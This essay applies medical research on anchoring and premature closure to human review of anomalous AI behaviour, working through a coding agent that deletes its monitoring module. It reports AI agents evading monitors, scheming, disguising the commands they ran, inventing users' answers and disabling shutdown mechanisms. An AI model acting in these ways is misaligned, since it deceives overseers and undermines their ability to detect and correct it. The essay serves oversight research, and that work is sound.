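# Premature Closure and Anchoring in Human Review of Anomalous AI Outputs

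## Anomalous AI outputs and the explanations reviewers choose between

An anomalous output is a statement or action by an AI system that its overseers did not expect and cannot immediately explain. The reviewer is the person who reads the record of the output and decides what caused it. That record is usually a transcript, which stores the model's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. The initial frame is the first explanation that anyone attaches to the anomaly, such as "bug", "deception" or "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules). It may come from the reviewer, a colleague or the software that raised the alert. Most research on how a first explanation distorts the reading of later evidence comes from medicine, and there is much less on people who review AI systems.

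Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision, to make a slow service respond faster. The agent edits several files and also deletes the module that logs its commands for human overseers. A monitoring program raises an alert, and a reviewer must explain why the agent deleted the module. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who investigate such cases, opens with a similar deletion and offers one innocent explanation, that the agent was trying to reduce delays. Aditya and Gerson, who work on the same problem, start with an agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it. They write that this looks like a smoking gun but may still be confusion.

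The example is realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to check 8,600 real coding sessions for "monitor evasion", meaning that an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. It found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff. A case could count as severe on its consequences alone, so these rates don't establish the agents' motives.

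### Eight explanations for one deletion

At least eight explanations fit the same alert, and they call for different responses.

| Explanation | What happened in the example | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fault | A wrong path setting pointed a routine clean-up command at the monitoring folder | Repair the setting and restore the module |
| Lack of skill | The agent took the module for dead code | Require a person's approval for deletions |
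| Ambiguous instructions | The engineer asked for every source of delay to go, and the module caused delay | State that monitoring stays |
| Manipulated prompt | An outsider planted an instruction in a file that the agent read | Treat it as a security breach and close the route |
| Test or game | The agent took the codebase for a puzzle or simulation with nothing real at stake | Correct the cues that misled it, and look for the same belief elsewhere |
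| Exploited scoring rule | Training had rewarded fast test runs, and the tests ran faster without the module | Fix the score and retrain |
| Deliberate subversion | The agent wanted to hide its later actions | Restrict the model and search its earlier work |
| Faulty detector | The module moved to another folder, and the monitor reported a deletion | Correct the detector |

Most of these explanations have documented examples. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched transcripts that users had posted on X for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of users or developers, and gathered 698 incidents. In one, a coding tool erased a whole drive after a request to clear a cache, which may have been incompetence. In another, a stranger talked an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury into handing over about $270,000 in tokens. Ambiguity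 explains one of the better-known alarming cases. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. In an example involving simulations, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told its models during security tests that they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

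Anthropic has also described cases at the other end of the table, in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. Detectors produce false positives too. To catch them, Transluce had a second model argue for an innocent explanation of every case the first had marked severe. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that some of the incidents they report may rest on fake transcripts or exaggerated accounts of ordinary errors.

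More than one row can apply to the same case. In one session that Transluce examined, a tool for putting questions to the user broke and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices and recorded them as decisions. The infrastructure failed first, but the agent was responsible for the invention, which a reviewer who wrote only "tool fault" would have missed. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* sorts AI failures into types and likewise notes that a single case may fit several.

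### Mistake or misalignment

The explanations in the table can also be grouped more coarsely by whether the agent knew it was acting badly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a bad action as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and as misalignment if the system knew that the action violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway.

A wrong path setting, a misread module and an unclear instruction all lead to mistakes, while deliberate subversion is misalignment. A faulty detector involves neither, since the agent did nothing wrong. The other three explanations can involve either. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may or may not believe the engineer wants it to. An agent that games its score may have only a rough idea of what the engineer wants, or may understand fully and pursue the score anyway. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on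 distinguishing such cases, found that this kind of gaming was strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones.

An agent that believes it is in a simulation is the hardest to classify, because it may know that it is breaking a rule and also believe that nobody can be hurt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in July 2026, when agents in its security tests acted against real people. Its report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real. AISI (2026) then separately studied why the model had acted as it did.

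Even whether a model "knew" may have no clear answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one part of a model drives an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it. The post provisionally treats a motivation as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. This kind of inquiry, called model forensics, investigates why a model took a concerning action by forming and testing rival explanations.

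### The cost of a wrong verdict

According to the post, a simple text filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if the agent was confused. But if the agent meant to escape oversight, it will get around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection. A reviewer who wrongly concludes that the agent was confused therefore leaves the model running with a filter it can evade. The developer also misses an early warning when it would have been most useful.

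The opposite error also does harm. The developer may withdraw a useful model, or spend weeks looking for a motive that never existed, while the wrong path setting stays in place and causes another deletion. Repeated false alarms also make a true case harder to believe. The post lists sensational reporting about AI among the reasons people will doubt one.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to those two words on other grounds. They argue that, in official inquiries into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, such labels direct investigators to the model's behaviour and away from the design of its environment and managers' decisions. On this view, reviewers could correctly conclude that the model was subversive and still stop the inquiry too early.

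Reviewers can be drawn toward explanations that involve intent or toward mundane ones. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that people readily attribute beliefs and desires to anything that acts in a human-like way, and that researchers who already worry about rogue AI may over-interpret evidence for it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also see over-interpretation in misalignment research, which they blame partly on vague concepts and weak causal tests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues deliberately leaned the other way, instructing their automated classifier to classify doubtful cases as mundane errors. That rule is sensible for counting incidents, where false entries would inflate the trend, but for a reviewer explaining a single deletion, it would be an initial frame that could anchor their judgment like any other.

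The evidence does not support a general presumption that anomalous outputs are benign, either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour with benign explanations, but the list is meant to show that such explanations occur and gives no base rate. AISI took a more systematic approach in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, varying twelve features of the setting over more than 600,000 runs of 23 models. Roughly half of the change in unsanctioned behaviour came from features that bear on a model's incentives, such as a conflict between its goals and those of its operators, and the other half came from features such as clearer instructions. AISI acknowledges that a different choice of features might have given a different split.

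### Five biases in the running example

Suppose now that the alert reaches the reviewer under the heading "possible sabotage".

Anchoring means adjusting too little from an early piece of information when later evidence arrives. The reviewer starts out nearly sure of sabotage. Then the transcript shows that the same command removed forty other files, most of them trivial, which fits a botched clean-up much better than an attempt at concealment. The reviewer keeps reading and agrees that this evidence matters, but moves only from nearly sure to fairly sure, which is too small a change.

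The Betsy Lehman Center's *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023), a one-page list for clinicians, defines premature closure as accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it. A different reviewer finds that the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, mentions delays. This reviewer enters "performance clean-up" and closes the case without measuring whether the module slowed anything down or reading the rest of the transcript. The reviewer settled too early on an innocent explanation, but premature closure can favour any explanation.

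Confirmation bias affects which evidence a reviewer seeks and favours. A reviewer who suspects sabotage searches the transcript for "monitor" and "oversight", finds both, and counts them as support, although an agent innocently tidying the folder would have written the same words. It would be more useful to ask a question whose answer would differ between the rival explanations, such as whether the agent also removed other slow modules. People seldom ask such questions unprompted. *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015), a commentary on a missed diagnosis, cites a study in which only 17% of medical students looked for information that could distinguish between the main possibilities.

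Diagnostic momentum is the growing certainty of a label as it passes from person to person without new evidence. The University of Pittsburgh's *Selected Biases*, a teaching sheet, describes it as giving too much weight to the input of earlier intermediaries. For example, a night engineer might write "sabotage?" in a note. A colleague leaves out the question mark in the morning summary, and by the afternoon a manager is telling the board about a confirmed case, though nobody has opened the transcript since the night before.

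Automation bias is accepting a machine's output too readily and neglecting evidence against it. The monitor attaches a summary, "agent disabled logging to avoid detection", with a confidence score of 97%. The reviewer signs off without looking in the next folder, where the module is intact. Reviewers can hardly avoid relying on machines because there is so much material to review. In one search for security incidents, Anthropic used Claude to go through 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

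Clinical writers distinguish these biases differently. The Pittsburgh sheet lists anchoring and diagnostic momentum under premature closure, while Etchells treats confirmation bias as one contributor to a broader tendency to anchor. The narrower senses are more useful for finding a remedy, because extra evidence may help a reviewer who stopped too soon but is much less likely to help one who discounts any new evidence.

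### Why medicine is the comparison

Doctors, too, work from incomplete evidence, often in a hurry, and one symptom can have many causes. Etchells describes a 61-year-old man with burning pain and numbness in his left foot. His doctor diagnosed peripheral neuropathy, a nerve disorder. The man came back six times in about two months, and each time clinicians repeated the diagnosis without a documented full examination of the leg. A scan in an emergency department finally showed a completely blocked artery, which his surgeons thought had probably caused the pain all along. He lost the leg above the knee. Foot pain can come from the nerves, the joints or the blood vessels, just as a missing module can result from a path setting, a planted instruction or a motive. Etchells also compares two ways of introducing such a patient, as a return visit for neuropathy or as unexplained and worsening foot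 pain. Similarly, "agent sabotage" assumes a cause, while "monitoring module missing after agent run" describes only what was found. Time pressure can be as severe in AI, where Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response to a scheming incident may need information within hours or even minutes.

The comparison with medicine is limited because medicine has catalogued its diseases and often knows how common they are. Etchells reports that 15% of primary-care patients with foot pain had a poor arterial supply, which is reason enough to consider it every time. Nobody has such a figure for deleted monitoring modules. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that public transcripts cannot supply one, because they do not show how often a model could have schemed and did not. The list of known causes is also incomplete. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Claude Opus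 4.5 invented web search results. This looked like deception, but the model had treated the situation as an attempt to plant instructions in its input, which it had been trained to ignore. Few reviewers would have listed that explanation, and any list of eight may also omit the right one for the next anomaly.

A second difference is that a model writes much of its own record and might shape it to mislead the reviewer. Patients forget things and sometimes hide them, but they do not usually shape the medical record to mislead the doctor. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found while investigating the Hugging Face incident that agents had worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such substitutions, all small in scale. The chain of thought can also mislead without any tampering. Shaffer Shane and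 colleagues caution that it does not always reflect what drives a model's output, so a line about concealing something from the user may not indicate genuine scheming.

The third difference, which favours the AI reviewer, is that a developer can sometimes rerun a case from an earlier point with one detail changed, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. In this method, called resampling, the developer restarts the model from a chosen point in its transcript with, for example, the instruction clarified or the module renamed. Resampling can show how often the agent deletes the module under each condition, while the original transcript shows only that it did so once. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the developer must at least have kept the message history and a snapshot of the file system. Even then, the rerun may differ from the original if the agent was using live outside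 services.

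## When holding to a first explanation is an error

A reviewer who keeps the first explanation after seeing evidence against it may be reasoning well. If careless clean-ups caused almost all earlier deletions of this kind, one odd detail shouldn't outweigh that history. Whether the reviewer is biased depends on how much the detail should have changed their confidence, which Bayes' rule can help calculate.

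In words, take the probability of an explanation before the new evidence and multiply it by how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Do this for every explanation, then scale the results so that they add up to one. Autzen (2022), in *Diagnostic Parsimony*, a philosophical paper on medical diagnosis, writes the rule with H for a hypothesis and S for a set of symptoms:

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / P(S)

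P(H) is the prior, P(S | H) is the likelihood, and P(H | S) is the posterior, the probability of the explanation after observing the symptoms. P(S), the sum of prior times likelihood over all the explanations, scales the result.

### The deleted module in numbers

This example uses the coding agent that deleted its monitoring module, with three explanations in place of the eight. All the numbers that follow are invented. The deletion could be a technical mistake, such as a wrong path setting; a misread instruction, which is also a mistake in the sense defined earlier but needs a different repair; or deliberate subversion. The reviewer reads the agent's closing summary to the engineer, which doesn't mention the deletion. Agents sometimes leave out routine steps, so the omission has a probability of 0.1 under either innocent explanation. A deliberately subversive agent would leave the deletion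 out more often, say with probability 0.5.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the omission | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical mistake | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.667 |
| Misread instruction | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.125 |
| Deliberate subversion | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.208 |

The probability of subversion rises from 0.05 to about 0.21, because the omission is five times as probable under subversion as under the other two explanations. A second reviewer thinks "agents leave things out all the time" and moves on. This in effect assigns the omission the same likelihood under all three explanations, so the reviewer's estimate stays at 0.05. Both reviewers are right to still consider a technical mistake the most probable cause, but the second is wrong to treat the omission as uninformative.

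### The threshold for escalation

The gap between 0.05 and 0.21 matters if it changes what the reviewer does. Autzen sets out a rule from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer for when a doctor should treat a patient without being certain of the disease. The doctor should treat if its probability exceeds

T = 1 / (1 + ΔB/ΔH)

where ΔB is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and ΔH is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the reviewer, "treating" means escalating: handing the case to a security team and restricting the agent in the meantime. If missing a real case costs nine times as much as raising a false alarm, the ratio is 9 and the threshold is 0.10.

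Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of one unit and a miss as a loss of nine. For the reviewer who puts the probability of a real problem at 0.21, the expected loss is about 1.9 units from closing the case and about 0.8 from escalating it, so that reviewer escalates. For the reviewer who puts it at 0.05, the expected loss is 0.45 from closing and 0.95 from escalating, so that reviewer closes the case. The second reviewer's decision is sensible given the estimate, but the estimate is wrong. A supervisor who checked only whether the decision fit the estimate would miss the error.

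Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derived two thresholds. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and orders a test in between. The less a test costs or harms, the wider the range between the thresholds. Resampling endangers no patient, so it should be worth doing across a wide range of suspicion levels. But *Medicine in words and numbers*, a survey comparing scales for expressing probability, warns that the threshold approach is valid only if the doctor's probability estimate is reasonably accurate and unbiased, and adds that people are poor estimators.

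### Starting from sabotage

The reviewer who saw the heading "possible sabotage" starts with different probabilities, say 0.30 for a technical mistake, 0.10 for a misread instruction and 0.60 for subversion. The developer then reruns the case with an added line clarifying that monitoring must stay, and the agent leaves the module alone. Suppose the likelihood of that result is 0.3 under a technical mistake, 0.9 under a misread instruction and 0.1 under subversion. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.06. After dividing by their sum, the probability of subversion should fall to 0.25, below the 0.375 for each of the two innocent explanations.

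The likelihood of 0.1 already allows for the possibility that the agent behaved only because the new line drew attention to the module. An anchored reviewer who uses that possibility as a reason to stay near 0.60 counts it twice. The correct figure of 0.25 is still above the threshold, so both reviewers escalate, but the anchored one has the team look for a motive when an innocent cause is three times as probable.

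If the reviewer had started from the earlier priors, the same rerun would have left the probability of subversion at about 0.01. Two people can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree because their priors differed. A prior of 0.60 is defensible if about 60% of the monitor's "possible sabotage" alerts have proved correct, but the heading alone does not justify it. Past cases in which investigators found benign explanations for alarming behaviour could inform a prior, though not a precise one. Reviewers may reasonably hold different priors, but their likelihoods should not depend on which explanation they heard first. A reviewer can check this by asking how they would have interpreted the same rerun if the alert had been headed "clean-up error".

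### Four routes to error

A reviewer can do every calculation correctly and still make a mistake by never opening the agent's summary. Whether stopping early is premature depends on whether the unread material could change the decision. If the prior probability of subversion is 0.05 and the decision threshold is 0.10, evidence a little more than twice as probable under subversion as otherwise would reverse the decision, and an unread summary could easily contain such evidence. If the prior were 0.001, a reversal would require evidence more than a hundred times as probable under subversion, and closing the case within a minute might be sensible. Speed alone does not make a closure premature, though records of how long doctors wait before ordering a test can help show when a label has cut a search short.

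**Misweighing the evidence.** Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, discusses a 44-year-old man with a headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy suggested vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors prescribed steroids and a second drug, and he felt better. Newman-Toker thinks the team probably overvalued this improvement. Steroids also relieve the swelling around brain tumours, so the improvement did little to show which diagnosis was right. Over the following months, scans showed the masses growing. The team kept the diagnosis, although the growth should have counted against vasculitis. A second biopsy, four months after the man first came in, found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

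A reviewer could make the same mistake with a repair. If someone corrects the path setting and a week passes without another deletion, the reviewer may take that as confirmation that the setting was the cause. But an agent that deletes monitoring only when it has something to hide could easily go a week without a deletion too.

**It is an error to count a repeated label as new evidence.** In the same case, a later review of the notes showed that the vasculitis diagnosis had gradually gone from "provisional" to certain, both in the chart and in the doctors' minds. The pathologist's doubts had not properly reached the treating team, and the treating team did not pass on its own doubts.

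A copied label adds no evidence, because the copyist would write the same word whichever explanation was true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the night engineer read part of the transcript before writing "sabotage?", and that such a note is three times as probable when there is sabotage as when there isn't. The note should raise the probability of sabotage from 0.05 to about 0.14. A manager who treats the note and the morning summary and afternoon briefing that repeat it as three independent findings multiplies the odds by three each time and arrives at about 0.59. Either figure justifies escalation, but only 0.59 would justify telling the board that sabotage is the likelier explanation. A colleague who read the transcript without seeing the note would add real evidence.

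If the reviewer never considers subversion, the true cause, its prior is zero and no evidence can raise its probability. The two innocent explanations then share all the probability, at about 0.84 and 0.16. The omission is equally probable under both, so reading the summary doesn't change these figures. The reviewer could read the entire transcript carefully and still not identify subversion as the cause.

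A milder form of this error occurs when the cause is not named but is covered by "other". Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others were given a longer list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list, while the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69% on the longer one. Gastroenteritis received 31% on the short list and 16% on the longer one. The wording also affected recommendations. Among 148 medical students considering a woman with fever and headache, 20% recommended a head scan when the description named only sinusitis as a possible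 cause, and 32% did when it named four others as well.

The effect can also inflate the estimated probability of whichever explanation a question names. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians to each estimate the probability of just one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, yet the average estimates added up to 164%. By analogy, a reviewer who sees only the question "is this sabotage?" in an alert is likely to overestimate the probability. Adding "deliberate subversion" to a form would probably raise its judged probability too. The experiments with longer lists did not test which list gave more accurate estimates, so the higher estimate could be better or worse.

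### The defence of quick diagnosis

Some doctors think the vocabulary of bias does more harm than good. Dhaliwal (2017), in *Premature closure?*, points out that a physician who makes a hard diagnosis from a few clues is praised as brilliant, but colleagues call the same reasoning premature closure when the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Suppose a patient has pain in the side and blood in the urine, but a scan shows no kidney stone. A doctor who still believes there is a stone would be seen as anchoring until the patient came back the next day with the stone. The prior probability of a stone may have been high enough that one was still likely after a negative scan.

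Dhaliwal draws on an experiment by Zwaan and colleagues in which 37 physicians looked for biases in written cases. The physicians found more biases when they learned that the working diagnosis had been wrong, and they disagreed about which biases were present. Even when the diagnosis was right, they reported an average of 1.75 biases. Dhaliwal is attacking the belief that wrong answers must come from a different kind of thinking than right ones, which a reader's response published with *Premature closure?* (2017) calls the "hypothesis of special cause".

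This is a serious objection to judging reviewers by results, and it applies to any later analysis of a famous AI incident. It is weaker against the Bayesian standard, which depends only on what the evidence supported at the time. The reviewer who escalates when the probability of subversion is 0.21 will find none in about four cases out of five, but escalating will have been the correct decision in every case.

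Dhaliwal also argues that knowledge improves accuracy more than self-scrutiny does. A doctor who has never heard of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, cannot diagnose it by watching for biases. In a later editorial, *‘This time is different’* (2024), he cites in support an experiment by Mamede and colleagues on 68 trainee doctors. The researchers tested how well each trainee could recall the features that separate similar diseases. A week later they presented written cases, half of which contained a misleading detail, such as a family history of dementia in a confused patient who lacked vitamin B12. Trainees with less knowledge were misled more often. Both they and the more knowledgeable trainees took longer over the cases with misleading details, so extra thinking time did not explain the difference. Norman, Pelaccia and Wyer (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical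 reasoning*, also present evidence against blaming diagnostic error on fast thinking alone.

Dhaliwal accepts that shortcuts become biases where expertise is missing, so his defence gives only limited support to reviewers of AI systems. An emergency doctor has seen many kidney stones and often learns how the case ended. Few reviewers can have seen many deleted monitoring modules, and they may never learn the true cause of an anomaly. Until they have had that kind of practice, their quick judgements deserve less trust than the doctor's.

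### When two explanations are true together

The calculations above assume that exactly one of the explanations is true. That assumption often fails, but people seem to make it anyway. Redelmeier and Shafir (2023), in *The Fallacy of a Single Diagnosis*, tested this with five short scenarios about people who might have COVID. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that a test for another infection had come back positive in one and negative in the other. The participants, 1,104 members of the public and 200 health-care workers, each read one version of one scenario.

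Respondents read about a careful 25-year-old with a runny nose and a cough who was waiting for his COVID result in a place where 3% of tests were positive. When he also had flu, 49% judged his chance of COVID to be below that rate, compared with 34% when he did not (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.94). When he had instead been socialising indoors without a mask, the figures were 22% with flu and 8% without. Health-care workers read about an unvaccinated intensive-care nurse, and 17% put her chance of COVID below average if she had mononucleosis, compared with 5% if she didn't. Another scenario gave no average rate and asked respondents to compare two friends who had been to the same concert. When the friend with a cough had tested negative for strep throat, 86% thought that friend was more likely than the other to have COVID, compared with 51% when the test was positive.

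After a positive flu test, it is correct to judge COVID somewhat less likely than after a negative one, even if the two infections strike independently. Once flu accounts for a patient's cough, the cough is no longer a reason to suspect COVID, whereas a patient with a negative flu test still has a cough that needs explaining. Redelmeier and Shafir call the reduction a fallacy because flu gives no protection against COVID, but the reduction doesn't depend on protection. In a study they cite of 1,207 patients with symptoms, 7% of those with another infection had COVID, against 10% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. They reply that their respondents shifted by much more. But their odds ratios compare how many people chose an answer, while the patient study compares how many people were infected, so the two can't be compared directly. The experiments show that confirming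 one cause makes people, including clinicians, rate another as less likely, but not how much of that reduction is excessive.

In the case of the deleted module, suppose the reviewer gave subversion a 1% chance before the alert and 5% after it. An engineer then finds a wrong path setting that would have deleted the module whatever the agent intended. The deletion is then no longer evidence about the agent's motives, so the probability should return to 1%, not zero. Anything the path setting doesn't explain, such as the omission from the summary, still counts and can raise the probability again.

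Faults and misconduct are sometimes related, although that reasoning assumes they aren't. In the session where the agent invented the user's answers, a broken tool had given it the opportunity to do so. A reviewer who finds a misconfigured system may therefore have more reason to examine what the model did with it.

Autzen identifies a logical error that makes a single explanation look safer than it is. Suppose a patient has the symptoms of pneumonia and is also coughing up blood, which pneumonia sometimes causes but an airway tumour can also cause. A doctor who diagnoses only pneumonia means pneumonia without a tumour, and should compare the probability of that with the probability of both. The error is to compare "pneumonia and a tumour" with "pneumonia", which includes patients who also have a tumour and so can never be less probable. Pneumonia without a tumour will usually be more probable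 than both in a young, healthy patient, but it may not be in an elderly smoker. Likewise, a reviewer who writes "wrong path setting" should compare "wrong path setting, agent behaved properly" with "wrong path setting, agent misbehaved".

Two ordinary causes together can also be more probable than one dramatic cause that would explain everything. Suppose a tenth of systems have a faulty path setting, a tenth have a tool that cuts summaries short, the two faults occur independently, and one agent in 500 is subversive. If the two faults together explain the deletion and the omission as well as subversion does, they are five times as probable. Deception is a tempting explanation partly because it accounts for so many oddities at once.

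Reviewers still have reason to look for a connection between causes. *Hickam's Dictum* (Aberegg, Poole and Locke, 2024), named after the saying that patients can have as many diseases as they please, studied patients with several diagnoses. According to MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam's Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge*, 40% of the multiple diagnoses in the articles they reviewed were causally linked, and all 220 published case records had a unifying diagnosis. Published teaching cases may favour neat solutions, so the second figure probably overstates how common unifying diagnoses are in ordinary practice. Unrelated causes may be rarer, but they are also easier to miss. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, physicians watched video cases of patients with more than one disease and found it harder to detect both when the diseases were less related.

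### How often reviewers err

Bayes' rule gives the right answer for a stated set of priors and likelihoods, but it can't show how often real reviewers depart from that answer or by which of the four routes. Estimates of error rates in medicine vary too much to apply here, and some depend on whether the symptoms are traditional, a category with no equivalent for deleted monitoring modules. Newman-Toker puts the overall rate of diagnostic error at typically 10% to 15%, and cites figures for missed strokes that range from 4% when the symptoms are traditional to 64% when they are not.

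Even the medical figures are hard to obtain, because errors often surface long after the diagnosis, doctors seldom record their reasoning in enough detail, and experts disagree about what the correct process would have been. Studies of AI review could avoid some of these problems. A researcher can plant a known fault or instruction in a test system, give reviewers the transcript under different headings, and count how many find the cause.

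## Clinical evidence that a first label changes what doctors do next

Emergency departments offer something close to a natural experiment, because a nurse records the reason for each visit before a doctor sees the patient, and nurses may word it differently. If someone with long-standing heart failure arrives short of breath, one nurse may write "shortness of breath" and another "SOB/CHF", adding the abbreviation for congestive heart failure. The second note names a cause, often the right one, but the breathlessness could also come from a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs that can kill quickly and needs different treatment.

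### A diagnosis in the triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, compared the two kinds of note in the records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs from 2011 to 2018. Their sample covered 108,019 emergency visits, at 104 sites, by patients with diagnosed heart failure who came in short of breath. Nurses had named heart failure in 4,392 of the notes, or about 4%. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers arrived at these figures:

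| Outcome | Note names heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | +15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
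| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

Doctors were about a third less likely to test for a clot when the note mentioned heart failure, and when they did test, they took longer to do so. Yet about the same share of patients turned out to have a clot within 30 days, whether or not the note mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues infer that patients with the label were not at lower risk, and that doctors who saw it diagnosed clots later.

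The difference in testing is solid, but the difference in emergency department diagnoses involves very few patients. Before adjustment, emergency doctors had found clots in 2 of 4,219 visits with the label and 231 of 97,699 without it. At the second rate, the labelled visits would have produced about ten. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but it amounts to only about eight people in eight years. Doctors also missed most clots at first, with or without the label. Of the 1,081 unlabelled patients who had a clot diagnosed within 30 days, only 231, about a fifth, were diagnosed in the emergency department. Ly and colleagues think that anchoring explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis, and they do not know whether the delays harmed anyone.

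### Whether the note was the cause

The notes were not assigned at random. Nurses presumably wrote "heart failure" more often when patients appeared to have it, and the records are consistent with this. About 44% of the labelled patients had been in hospital for heart failure in the previous year, compared with 26% of the others. Fewer of them had a racing heart (14% against 21%) or a recent cancer diagnosis (13% against 16%), both of which point towards a clot. Doctors would therefore have had good reason to test fewer of the labelled patients for a clot even without reading the note.

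The researchers adjusted for all of this. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so that differences in how cautious doctors are would not skew the results. But the hospital records contained only four of the seven factors doctors commonly use to estimate the risk of a clot, and coughing up blood was among those missing. The records also may not show that a nurse recognised a patient who comes in every few months with the same trouble. Or the patient may have told both the nurse and the doctor that it was the heart again, so the doctor could have been responding to the patient without reading the note. Ly and colleagues say they cannot exclude this.

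Their best defence is the 30-day result, because patients at truly lower risk should have had fewer clots. But the interval around that result is wide, allowing for a rate in the labelled group anywhere from about a fifth lower to a third higher. The argument also assumes that any clot found within 30 days was already there at the visit. Someone who spends a week in a hospital bed with heart failure can develop a new one, and if this happened more often to the labelled patients, it would hide a lower risk on arrival. This evidence doesn't show that either possibility is likely, but both are plausible.

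Aberegg and Graham objected to the word "anchoring", which psychologists first used to describe how people's estimates fall too close to an arbitrary number they have just seen. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?—Reply* (2023), Ly and Song agreed that the earlier studies used numerical anchors and that controlled experiments would be useful.

### A wrong diagnosis assigned at random

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, had already run a similar experiment with a mannequin that breathed, had a pulse and spoke with the voice of a doctor in another room. The mannequin played a 49-year-old man with chest pain who was having a heart attack, and each of 156 medical students in Basel played the doctor on call. The patient said his family doctor had sent him in. The researchers randomly varied the family doctor's description of the problem: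 a medical emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism. The rest of the patient's answers followed the same script for every student.

Of the students who heard no diagnosis, 92% identified the heart attack, as did 94% of those who heard the correct diagnosis. Only 27% of those who heard "pulmonary embolism" identified the heart attack, although the researchers gave them five minutes with the patient instead of four, and 60% of that group diagnosed an embolism.

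The researchers then tested the wrong label on physicians, who had typically been in practice for eight to ten years. Of the physicians given no label, 20 of 21 were right, compared with 15 of 23 given the wrong one. Experience seems to have given them some protection, but the gap is still large. It is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers stopped at about half the planned number once the difference crossed a preset boundary, and trials that stop for this reason tend to overstate effects.

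The label also affected what the participants did for the patient. Of the 52 students who heard the wrong diagnosis, 22 requested a D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, while nobody did in the group without a diagnosis. Four of the misled students requested troponin, which reveals damage to the heart muscle, compared with 14 in the other group. One gave aspirin, a standard early treatment for a heart attack, compared with nine. The physicians' actions shifted in much the same way, except that 21 of 23 either named the heart attack or ordered the full electrical tracing of the heart that would probably have revealed it, compared with 28 of the 52 misled students.

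The participants could reasonably give the family doctor's opinion some weight, but almost everyone who had heard no diagnosis reached the right one from the patient's answers. If asked, he described a pressing pain that spread to his left elbow and neck, and said that breathing did not make it worse and his legs were not swollen. Students given the wrong label typically asked only one question about the specific signs or risk factors of an embolism. Most of them showed premature closure by accepting the diagnosis without checking it.

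The case was too easy to show how much a correct label can help. Taken at face value, the results were one more correct diagnosis among 52 students with the right label and 34 fewer with the wrong one, so a family doctor would have to be right about 97% of the time for the labels to do more good than harm. In a harder case, a correct label would help more, and the required accuracy would be lower. An AI developer deciding whether its monitor should attach a suspected cause to each alert faces the same calculation, and would need to measure both effects on its own reviewers.

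### A misleading detail, first or last

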